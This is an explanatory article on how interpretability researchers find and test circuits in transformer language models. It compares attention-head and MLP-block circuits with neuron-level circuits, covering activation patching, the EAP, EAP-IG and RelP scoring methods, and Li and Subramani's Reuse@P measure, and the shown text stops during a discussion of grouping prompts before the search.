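# Consistency and task specificity of language model circuits: components compared with neurons

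## What a circuit is, and what consistency and specificity ask of it

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers think produces one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the name that should end a sentence. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network. A language model contains billions of learned numbers, too many to follow one by one, but a circuit has few enough parts for a person to examine. Researchers usually judge a circuit by removing it from the model, or by removing everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that these checks don't test whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, or whether those parts matter to that task in particular.

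### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Circuit research now builds on the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps. The vector at each position is the start of a running sum, the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

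A layer does its work in two steps. If x is the residual stream on entry, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

where each h is an *attention head* and m is the layer's *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, mixes information from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs simply add up, which is why an experimenter can take out one head and leave its neighbours running.

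An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a non-linear function, and projects the list back down to the width of the residual stream. Each hidden value, read just before this projection, is a *neuron*. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a modern model has thousands per layer. *Components* are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. *Unit* is the broader term for whatever a researcher builds a circuit from.

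### From parts to a circuit

Because every component adds to the same sum, its output can reach any later component. The model therefore forms a graph, with units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output can enter another's input. A circuit is a sparse subgraph, a small set of nodes and edges responsible for a given behaviour. Li and Subramani simplify this slightly by selecting only the nodes, which then determine the edges.

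The weak word in this definition is "responsible". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define "circuit" operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures performance. Calling a subgraph a circuit in this sense is a more modest and safer claim than saying it is *the* mechanism.

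The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In a sentence such as "Nick and John were talking, and Nick offered a drink to", the correct next word is "John", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them, at the second "Nick", mark the name as repeated. Others move that information to the end of the sentence, where it directs attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Few circuits found since have been explained as clearly, and most automatic searches return only a list of units with scores.

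### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Most circuit searches are based on an experiment called *activation patching*. An activation is the value a unit takes on a particular input, and patching overwrites it with the value the same unit took on a different input. The two inputs should be prompts that differ as little as possible. In an example from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), both prompts begin "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership". The clean prompt continues "Nick offered a nail to", and the answer is John. The corrupted prompt continues "John offered a nail to", and the answer is Nick.

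The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with its stored clean value.

If the third run moves towards "John", the unit carries information that separates the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the shift by the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Nick":

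effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

As a made-up example, suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after patching. Patching the unit restores 3 of the 6 points between the two prompts, so its effect is one half. Repeating the third run for every unit gives a ranking, but this takes one run per unit, so Li and Subramani score all units at once with gradient-based approximations.

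A patching result reflects only the difference between the two prompts. In the Nick and John pair, a unit that represents "the next word should be a name" has much the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little, even if the model could not answer without it. If the corrupted prompt instead has "Bob" as the giver, no name occurs twice, so the experiment also identifies units that detect repetition itself. Mueller and colleagues say that the choice of corrupted input largely defines the task.

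Patching can also put corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this *noising*, and calls patching clean activations into the corrupted run *denoising*. Noising shows which activations the model needs to keep its behaviour, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The same distinction gives the two usual tests of a whole circuit. A circuit is *necessary* if removing it from an otherwise intact model harms the behaviour, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. To remove, or *ablate*, a unit is to replace its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but erase the clue. Because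 removing enough units damages any model, Li and Subramani compare the loss from ablating a circuit with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of unit types.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy network in which unit C depends on units A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the output, but restoring A alone does not fix it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough to fix the output, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works. The second arrangement also occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name only after the heads that normally do so have been ablated. Ablation can therefore make an important unit look unnecessary.

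Strict versions of these tests are hard to pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied three idealised tests to several published circuits. One circuit passed two of the tests, another passed one, and the remaining circuits from real models passed none.

### How a circuit can pass both tests and still mislead

A circuit can pass tests of sufficiency and necessity even if the model never uses the whole circuit on any one prompt. Suppose a model has twenty units, and a name task like IOI has three sorts of prompts. The model answers the first sort with units 1 and 2, the second with units 3 and 4, and the third with units 5 and 6. A researcher pools the prompts and reports a circuit of units 1 to 6. This circuit is sufficient, because the model can answer every prompt with these six units alone. It is also necessary, because the model fails on every prompt without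 them, while removing six other units does no damage. But the model uses only two of the six units on any prompt, and a different two for each sort, so the researcher has combined three separate circuits into one.

In a different version of the model, units 1, 2 and 3 handle every prompt of every task. Unit 1 puts the tokens into a usable form, unit 2 retrieves the relevant earlier token, and unit 3 writes the answer. The set is again sufficient and necessary for the name task, and it is now identical on every prompt. But it is equally sufficient and necessary for addition. Someone studying how the model picks names would therefore find three units that the model needs for every task.

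The first model lacks *consistency*, which is high when most of the units that matter for one example of a task also matter for the others. The second lacks *specificity*. A circuit is specific when it matters more to its own task than the circuits of other tasks do. Li and Subramani test this by ablation. They remove the name task's circuit, measure the loss on names, and compare it with the loss on names after removing the circuit for another task, such as addition. Specificity therefore depends on which tasks are compared, and similar tasks may share units for good reasons.

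### Three ways for a circuit to recur

Researchers use "consistent" and "reproducible" for several different comparisons, and the results do not transfer from one to another.

- **Across examples.** The model, the task and the search method stay fixed, and only the prompt changes. This is what Li and Subramani mean by consistency.
- **Across repeated extractions.** The model and the task stay fixed, and the researcher repeats the search with a new sample of prompts, other settings or another algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated one search on a copying task and got circuits that differed in structure but did the same work.
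- **Across models.** The task stays fixed and the model changes. Unit numbers are then useless as a guide, because head 5 of layer 9 in one model has no counterpart by number in another. One has to compare what the units do, or how the circuit as a whole is built.

In the invented name task, every large sample of prompts contains all three sorts, so every extraction returns units 1 to 6. The search is perfectly repeatable even though the circuit changes from prompt to prompt.

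### The tasks and models of Li and Subramani

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity on six tasks. The last column gives the range of accuracy across their five main models before any ablation.

| Task | What the model must do | What the corrupted prompt changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two-digit numbers, as in "47 + 63 =" | The whole sum: another problem takes its place | 80–100% |
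| Boolean Logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One element, so that the truth value flips | 57–88% |
| IOI | Complete a sentence with the name that occurs once | Which of the two people is the giver | 100% |
| CopyColors MCQA | Read an object's colour in the prompt and give the letter of the matching option | The order of the options | 98–100% |
| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice school science question | The order of the options | 82–94% |
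| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder question of the same kind | The order of the options | 57–84% |

The five main models are:

- Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 2B Instruct (Google)
- Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-3B Instruct (Meta)
- Qwen3-4B (Alibaba)

The Instruct versions have had further training to follow instructions. A sixth model, OLMo-2-1B, serves only to track circuits over the course of training.

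The selection usefully includes both dissimilar and related tasks. Addition and school science have little in common, so if one circuit serves both, a shared method is unlikely to be the reason. The two ARC sets come from one benchmark and should resemble each other. Boolean Logic results are harder to interpret, because guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50% and the weakest model reaches only 57%. The selection also limits any general claim, since no model exceeds 4 billion parameters and no task requires extended writing or several steps of work.

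Across these tasks and models, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific. Much the same components appear on every prompt, and they matter about as much to other tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons are specific, since ablating them harms mainly their own task, but few of the neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so these circuits are not consistent.

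## Choosing the units and scoring them

Finding a circuit requires choosing its units and a method for scoring how much each one matters. Both choices affect the circuit's measured consistency and specificity. Li and Subramani scored both components and neurons with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

### Components or neurons

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components. It also has 239,616 neurons, about a thousand per component.

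| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 234 | 239,616 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 | 700 | 229,376 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 | 1,188 | 350,208 |

Heads greatly outnumber MLP blocks, which make up only 28 of the 700 components in Llama-3.2-3B. But each block counts as one component even though it contains thousands of neurons (9,216 in Gemma 2 2B).

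A neuron-level circuit contains no attention heads. The heads still run, but the search cannot select them because neurons exist only inside MLP blocks. This matters most for tasks that depend on moving information between tokens. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists entirely of heads, so a neuron-level search could not return any part of it. Component-level and neuron-level circuits therefore differ both in the size of their units and in whether they can include attention.

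### Why neurons are read before the down projection

In the models above, an MLP block turns its input x into an output m in two stages:

h = σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)

m = Dh

G, U and D are learned matrices, σ is a non-linear function that acts on each coordinate separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The neurons are the coordinates of h, and D is the *down projection*. Researchers could also use the coordinates of m as units, and often did in earlier comparisons of neurons with other units.

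Suppose only one neuron's activation differs between two prompts. The down projection multiplies that activation by a column of D, which usually has a non-zero entry for every coordinate of m. A circuit therefore needs one unit to capture the change in h, but thousands to capture the resulting change in m.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation. Because σ acts on each coordinate of h separately, the axes of h matter to the computation, which makes them a *privileged basis*. The axes of m, by contrast, could be rotated, and the model would make the same predictions if the weights that read from and write to the residual stream were adjusted to match. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the scores fit it. Neurons have more extreme scores than output coordinates, so a few neurons account for more of the total effect.

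### The test on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the choice on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the units and 40 more to test the circuit. The two prompts in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

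To test a circuit, they kept its units and set all other units of the same kind to their average activation. They then measured m, here the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, and calculated two scores:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

m(circuit) is the model's score when only the circuit's units keep their real activations, m(rest) is the score when only the other units do, and m(nothing) is the score when none do. If the intact model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6 and the rest alone 0.4, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. The two scores are graded versions of sufficiency and necessity.

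Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The difference was about as large in Gemma 2 2B. With RelP as the scoring method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

The ablation behind that figure covers only neurons, so all the attention heads were still working. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron once for each token position at which it matters. Neuron 4140 of layer 17, which responds to plural nouns, appears twice in one of their circuits, at the subject and at the preposition after it. They averaged the scores over 300 pairs before choosing the neurons. A neuron can therefore be chosen because it matters a little on every prompt or a great deal on a few, so a small circuit of this kind could still be inconsistent.

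A second experiment gives more direct evidence that at least some neurons play the same role across many examples of a task. Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a high score. Rescaling this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions.

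### SAE features

Many researchers doubt that neurons are good units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They build circuits from learned features instead. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer vector f in which nearly all entries are zero:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

x = decode(f) + e

W, b and c are learned, g is a non-linear function that sets many entries to zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain. Each entry of f has its own direction in activation space, called an *SAE feature*. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable idea, such as "plural noun".

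The last term, e, is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it can be large. When Li and Subramani used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs left from 6% of the variance on their prompts unexplained at the first layer to 53% at a late one. Experimenters have to include this error to keep the model's behaviour intact, although nobody can interpret it. Using neurons introduces no such error and requires no extra training.

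In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits when they used integrated gradients, an older scoring method. With RelP, the two were about the same size, at least for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They conclude that researchers should exhaust the possibilities of neurons before turning to learned features. The evidence for equal size comes mostly from one grammatical task with templated sentences, so the result may not extend to messier behaviour. Li and Subramani nevertheless cite it as a reason for choosing neurons, and in their own check on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were similar to neurons in consistency and specificity.

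### Scoring every unit with one gradient

With a separate patching run for every neuron of Qwen3-4B on each of the 1,000 prompts that Li and Subramani used per task, a single task would take about 350 million runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all these results from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's output would change if an activation moved slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built a circuit search on it and named the search *edge attribution patching* (EAP). Applied to a single unit, the score is

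score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the unit's activation on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L measures how well the model does. Li and Subramani use the log-probability of the correct answer for L. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation a.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation a′.
3. Make one backward pass from L on the clean prompt, which gives ∂L/∂a for all units together.
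4. For each unit, multiply the change in activation by the gradient.

Suppose a hypothetical head's output has only two coordinates. Its clean output is (2, 0), its corrupted output is (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). Patching changes the output by (−2, 1), so the score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.3. EAP's estimate is that patching this head would lower the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.3, which would cut the probability to roughly a quarter of its clean value.

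For a neuron, a is a single number. Because the down projection only multiplies and adds, the EAP score of an MLP block equals the sum of its neurons' scores. If a block has two neurons that score −3 and 0 on one prompt, then 0 and −3 on another, the block scores −3 on both prompts.

EAP assumes that the output changes linearly, but it often doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with real patching results on a task of completing Python function documentation, the scores matched weakly (R² = 0.27) and overstated the effects roughly twofold. The ranking of the scores was more useful than their values. On two of three tasks, EAP did better than ACDC, a slower search that does real patching, at recovering circuits that people had already worked out.

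### Integrated gradients and the zero-gradient problem

EAP fails badly when the output is flat at the clean activation. Suppose that the log-probability of the correct answer is

L = min(a, 2) − 2.5

so that it rises with a until a reaches 2 and then stays level. The clean activation is 4 and the corrupted one is 0. Real patching lowers L from −0.5 to −2.5, an effect of −2. But at a = 4 the gradient is zero, so the EAP score is −4 × 0 = 0, and the search discards a unit that matters a great deal.

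Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by taking the gradient at several points between the two prompts. A model cannot read a sentence halfway between two others, but it can process a blend of their token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. If z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) gives

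score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a

Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 steps were enough, and Li and Subramani use the same number, counting k from 0 to 4. If the activation in the example moves evenly with the blend, it takes the values 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The gradients at these values are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, so the score is −4 × 0.6 = −2.4. Hanna and colleagues count k from 1 to 5, which moves every point one step towards the clean prompt and gives a score of −1.6. Neither score is exactly −2, but both show that the unit matters.

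Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is inaccurate if most of the change happens in one stretch of the path. A related method, *conductance*, weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed in that step. EAP-IG still works fairly well in practice. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than either. EAP-IG requires a backward pass for each of its five steps.

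### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, goes back to a single backward pass and changes how the pass treats the non-linear parts of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a method that traces an output back through a network by dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The score keeps the form of EAP, but a coefficient ρ replaces the gradient:

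score = (a′ − a) · ρ

To get ρ, one computes a gradient while holding some quantities fixed, or *frozen*, at the values they took in the forward pass. The model's predictions stay the same. In a transformer there are four changes:

- **Normalisation.** Each layer rescales its input by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. RelP freezes the divisor.
- **Attention.** RelP freezes the weights that a head gives to the tokens, so the gradient passes only through the information the head moves.
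- **Activation functions.** RelP rewrites σ(u) as u × (σ(u)/u) and freezes the ratio in brackets.
- **Gated products.** RelP halves the gradient where an MLP block multiplies two signals together.

The last change, the *half rule*, prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's activation is the product of two signals with values 3 and 2, so it is 6. The gradient is 2 for the first signal and 3 for the second, so multiplying value by gradient gives each signal 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. Halving both gradients gives each signal 3, so the total matches the output.

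In the earlier example, min(a, 2) is 2 at a = 4, so the frozen ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 and the RelP score is −4 × 0.5 = −2, which equals the true effect. They match only because the corrupted activation is zero. If it were 1, the RelP score would be −1.5 and the true effect would be −1.

The score also depends on which prompt is used to compute ρ. Li and Subramani use the corrupted prompt, so they estimate the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run, the reverse of what EAP estimates. In the example, the ratio near a = 0 is 1, which gives a score of 4 for a true effect of 2. This reversal may be one of several reasons why EAP-IG and RelP often disagree about a task's circuit.

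Because RelP freezes attention, it gives units no score for any effect they have by changing where a later head attends. The IOI circuit depends on heads that work this way, but RelP still did well on the IOI task overall. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, and RelP came closer, especially for MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, against 0.006 for attribution patching.

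The advantage is less clear for circuits of whole components. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1. The score is the average distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks, RelP and plain EAP both scored 0.08, EAP-IG scored 0.10, and a random ranking scored 0.74. The best method for scoring units may therefore depend on whether they are components or neurons.

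### The corrupted prompt and the token positions

Like patching, all three formulas reflect only the difference between the two prompts. In CopyColors MCQA and the two ARC tasks, the corrupted prompt only reorders the answer options. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so all activations before the options are identical in the two runs. A neuron that helps retrieve a scientific fact while the model processes the question therefore scores zero at those tokens. The scoring favours units that connect the answer to its letter. All three tasks need this step, so some of the overlap between their circuits could come from how the prompts were corrupted.

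Arora and colleagues also scored units without a corrupted prompt, by setting a′ to zero. This helps with ordinary text, where a matching corrupted version may not exist, but units that are always active can then get high scores. In their case studies, including the one on state capitals, they found 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, and removed them by hand as uninformative. This is sensible when trying to explain one behaviour, but it would bias a study of specificity because it removes the least specific neurons before the measurement begins.

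A unit also has a separate score at every token. Li and Subramani sum these scores, so a head that scores −3 at one token and +3 at another gets a total of zero. A *position-aware* circuit instead treats the same head at two different tokens as two units, as in the agreement test. This is easy when all prompts follow one template, so that the fifth token, for example, always has the same role. In ordinary questions the fifth token's role varies, so a researcher first has to match tokens by role, such as "last word of the question". Summing avoids this step, but it probably raises measured consistency, since a head counts as the same unit on two prompts even if it acts on different parts of them.

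### Nodes, edges and the top K%

Edge attribution patching can score either units or the connections between them, called edges. For an edge from unit u to unit v, the formula uses the change in u's output and the gradient at v's input. GPT-2 small has 156 components but 32,491 edges, and the number of edges between neurons soon becomes unmanageable. Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and still had up to half a million possible edges per prompt.

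Because Li and Subramani select only nodes, their circuits keep connections that play no part in the task. On the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, the two node-based methods scored 0.45 and 0.41, several times worse than the edge-based ones. The model may also connect the same heads differently on two prompts, and a node circuit can hide this inconsistency.

The last decision is how many units to keep. Li and Subramani keep the top K% for each prompt, which gives a *per-example circuit*, and most of their results use K = 10. Syed et al. and Hanna et al. rank units by the absolute value of their scores, so units that work against the correct answer can also enter the circuit.

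At K = 10, a per-example circuit has 24 components in Gemma 2 2B, 70 in Llama-3.2-3B and 119 in Qwen3-4B. On addition prompts in Gemma 2 2B, an average of 23.7 of the 24 components EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two selections of 24 share at least 22. Much of the consistency in this case therefore comes from the size of the units and the value of K, regardless of what the model does on each prompt.

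For neurons, K = 10 gives circuits of roughly 23,000 to 35,000 units, about a hundred times as many as the 200 that were enough in the agreement test. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and ways of counting differ. But if a few hundred neurons produce most of the effect, most neurons in a K = 10 circuit have small scores, and slight differences between prompts could easily change which of these are included.

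## Measuring consistency across the examples of one task

Li and Subramani measure how much a circuit changes from prompt to prompt by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and counting how often each unit appears. They summarise the counts as *Reuse@P*, the average share of a per-example circuit that consists of units common across the task.

### How to compute Reuse@P

The calculation has four steps:

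1. Score every unit on each prompt and keep the top K%. This gives 1,000 per-example circuits of equal size.
2. For each unit, find the fraction of these circuits that contain it.
3. Keep the units whose fraction is at least P. They form the task circuit, S.
4. For each prompt, find what fraction of its circuit C lies in S, and average over the n prompts.

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose there are four prompts, with the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e}, {a, b, f, g} and {a, c, h, i}. Unit a appears in all four circuits, b and c appear in three each, and the other six units appear in one each. At P = 75%, the task circuit is {a, b, c}. It contains 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 2/4 of the units in the four circuits, respectively, so Reuse is 0.625. At P = 100%, only a is left, and Reuse falls to 0.25.

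Adding the frequencies of the units in S and dividing by the size of a circuit gives the same answer: (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.625. Units with frequencies below P contribute nothing, so at P = 100%, a unit is excluded if it is missing from the circuit for just one prompt out of 1,000.

Chance alone would give a Reuse of zero at K = 10% and P = 50%. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model, a unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, far below the 500 required to count as reused. A low score can therefore mean that some units recur much more often than they would by chance.

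### Components recur, but most neurons do not

At K = 10% and P = 50%, component-level circuits have a median Reuse of 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. Neuron-level circuits have medians of 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively. Each median is over 30 cases, one for each combination of the five main models and six tasks.

A stricter threshold lowers all these figures. For components scored with EAP-IG, mean Reuse is 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%, so more than a third of the components in an average circuit appear on every prompt. For neurons, Reuse is below 2% at P = 75% and practically zero at P = 85%. Li and Subramani report most results at P = 50% because most neuron scores are zero at any higher threshold. This is a lenient threshold for neurons, since a neuron can enter the task circuit and still be missing from half the prompts.

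Neurons stay far less consistent than components at every circuit size. At K = 30%, the EAP-IG median for components rises to 98.0%.

The neuron results differ a good deal between tasks. The table gives the approximate size of each task circuit with EAP-IG and K = 10%. The size is the number of neurons that appear in at least half of the task's per-example circuits.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
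|---|---|---|---|
| CopyColors MCQA | 6,870 | 6,770 | 4,700 |
| Boolean Logic | 2,860 | 2,730 | 2,680 |
| IOI | 1,820 | 1,550 | 1,100 |
| Addition | 850 | 920 | 1,330 |
| ARC Easy | 460 | 380 | 460 |
| ARC Challenge | 170 | 200 | 280 |
| *Size of one per-example circuit* | *23,960* | *22,940* | *35,020* |

CopyColors MCQA has the largest task circuit in all five main models, and ARC Challenge has the smallest. Differences in prompt variety probably explain part of this. Every CopyColors prompt is a question about the colour of an object in a short passage, whereas ARC questions cover many areas of school science and share little beyond the multiple-choice format. But variety can't explain all of it, because two-digit sums are very uniform and Addition still has a fairly small circuit.

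### What inflates the component figure

In Gemma 2 2B, component-level Reuse is between 91% and 100% on every task, but a random choice of MLP blocks would score about as high. With EAP-IG, nearly all 24 components of a 10% circuit come from the model's 26 MLP blocks. If a search picked 24 of these blocks at random for each prompt, each block would appear in about 24/26, or 92%, of the circuits. All 26 would pass the 50% threshold, and Reuse would be exactly 100%. A high score here therefore shows that the search selects MLP blocks over heads, but not that the model uses the same blocks on every prompt.

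A higher threshold would separate the two cases. At P = 95%, Reuse would fall to zero if blocks were chosen at random, because no block would reach the threshold, but it would stay high if the model depended on the same blocks each time.

Reuse can be more meaningful in the other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a 10% circuit has 70 components. On Addition, nearly every per-example circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which alone brings Reuse to 40%. The remaining 42 places go to attention heads, of which the model has 672. If the search filled these places at random, each head would appear on about 6% of prompts and none would reach 50%, but about 29 heads reach it. So heads in this model recur more than chance would predict, although the MLP blocks raise the overall score.

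### Consistency during training

Li and Subramani also tracked component-level Reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, whose developer publishes checkpoints, or copies of the model saved at different stages. They used ten checkpoints from a run of about 4 trillion tokens, with 500 prompts per task, EAP-IG and K = 10%. Eight come from the main stage of training. The other two were saved after separate *anneals*, short final runs on about 51 billion tokens of selected data with a falling learning rate.

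At P = 95%, Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage it was 19–26% on IOI, 7–19% on Addition, 0–15% on CopyColors and the ARC tasks, and 0–7% on Boolean Logic. These values are lower than the 88.6% above, but they use a much stricter threshold.

The early peak in Reuse can't reflect a settled way of solving Addition, ARC and CopyColors, because the model's accuracy on those tasks was still at chance. Perhaps a barely trained model processes all prompts in much the same way and becomes more selective as training continues, although the experiment does not test this.

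The anneals changed accuracy sharply, but their effect on Reuse differed by task. On CopyColors, accuracy rose from 38% to 98% and Reuse rose to 30–33%, while on IOI, Reuse fell to 7%. These results come from one small model, but they give reason not to treat consistency as a sign of skill.

### Noise, or several tasks under one name

Low Reuse has two possible explanations. The first is noise, because many units score near the cut-off and small errors in the scores determine which of them enter the circuit. Circuits also change when researchers repeat a search on resampled prompts, which suggests that noise contributes. The second is that people have labeled several tasks as one "task", and each has its own stable circuit.

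Reuse@P can't distinguish these cases. In the invented name task, each of three types of prompt relies on its own pair of units, so each unit appears on a third of the prompts if the types are equally common. Reuse at P = 50% is then zero, although the model is perfectly consistent within each type. With two equally common types, each unit would appear on exactly half the prompts and Reuse would be 100%, although the model would still use two separate circuits. Finding such groups requires comparing the circuits of individual prompts.

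### Prompt families in IOI

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 15 sentence templates and used each with both orders of the names. In ABBA order, the name that correctly completes the prompt comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In BABA order it comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They used 100 examples of each template in each order, for a total of 3,000 prompts.

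Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt. It starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the *signals* that made the head attend where it did. A signal is what one earlier component writes into the residual stream along one direction. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head's attention weight falls below a set threshold, records the removed signals as edges, and repeats the search for the heads that wrote them.

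Franco and colleagues traced every prompt that the model answered correctly, measured the distance between each pair of circuits as one minus their Jaccard index (the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either), and clustered the results. They concluded that none of their three models has a single IOI circuit:

- **GPT-2 small** has two clear families, one for each order of the names.
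- **Pythia-160M**, a model of similar size and design, has smaller families that follow the wording of the templates.
- **Gemma 2 2B** separates only weakly by either. Two prompts from the same template have circuits about as different as any two prompts in the set.

The families in GPT-2 and Pythia are hard to explain as noise, since random errors would not correspond to templates that the clustering did not use. The result for Gemma is less clear, because its circuits may depend on finer details of the prompt or its traces may be noisier.

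The clusters were weaker when the researchers compared only which components or edges the circuits contained, and sharpest when they included the direction of each signal. For example, head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 copies the answer in both name orders, but different signals direct it in each. In the Jack and Kelly sentence, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, which makes the head attend to her name. In the Justin and Daniel sentence, the answer comes first, so this cue would lead to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. But the signals differ however they are described, and a component-level circuit would not show this.

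Franco and colleagues propose summarising each family by a *representative circuit*, the traced circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in its family. Unlike a task circuit, it is a circuit the model used on some prompt.

### Grouping prompts before the search

A standard circuit search averages scores over all prompts, so it returns one circuit however many groups the prompts fall into. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens with a known mixture of two tasks, addition and *entity binding*. In entity binding, the model reads which box holds which object (for example, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and must name the object in one of the boxes. They kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit matches the full model.

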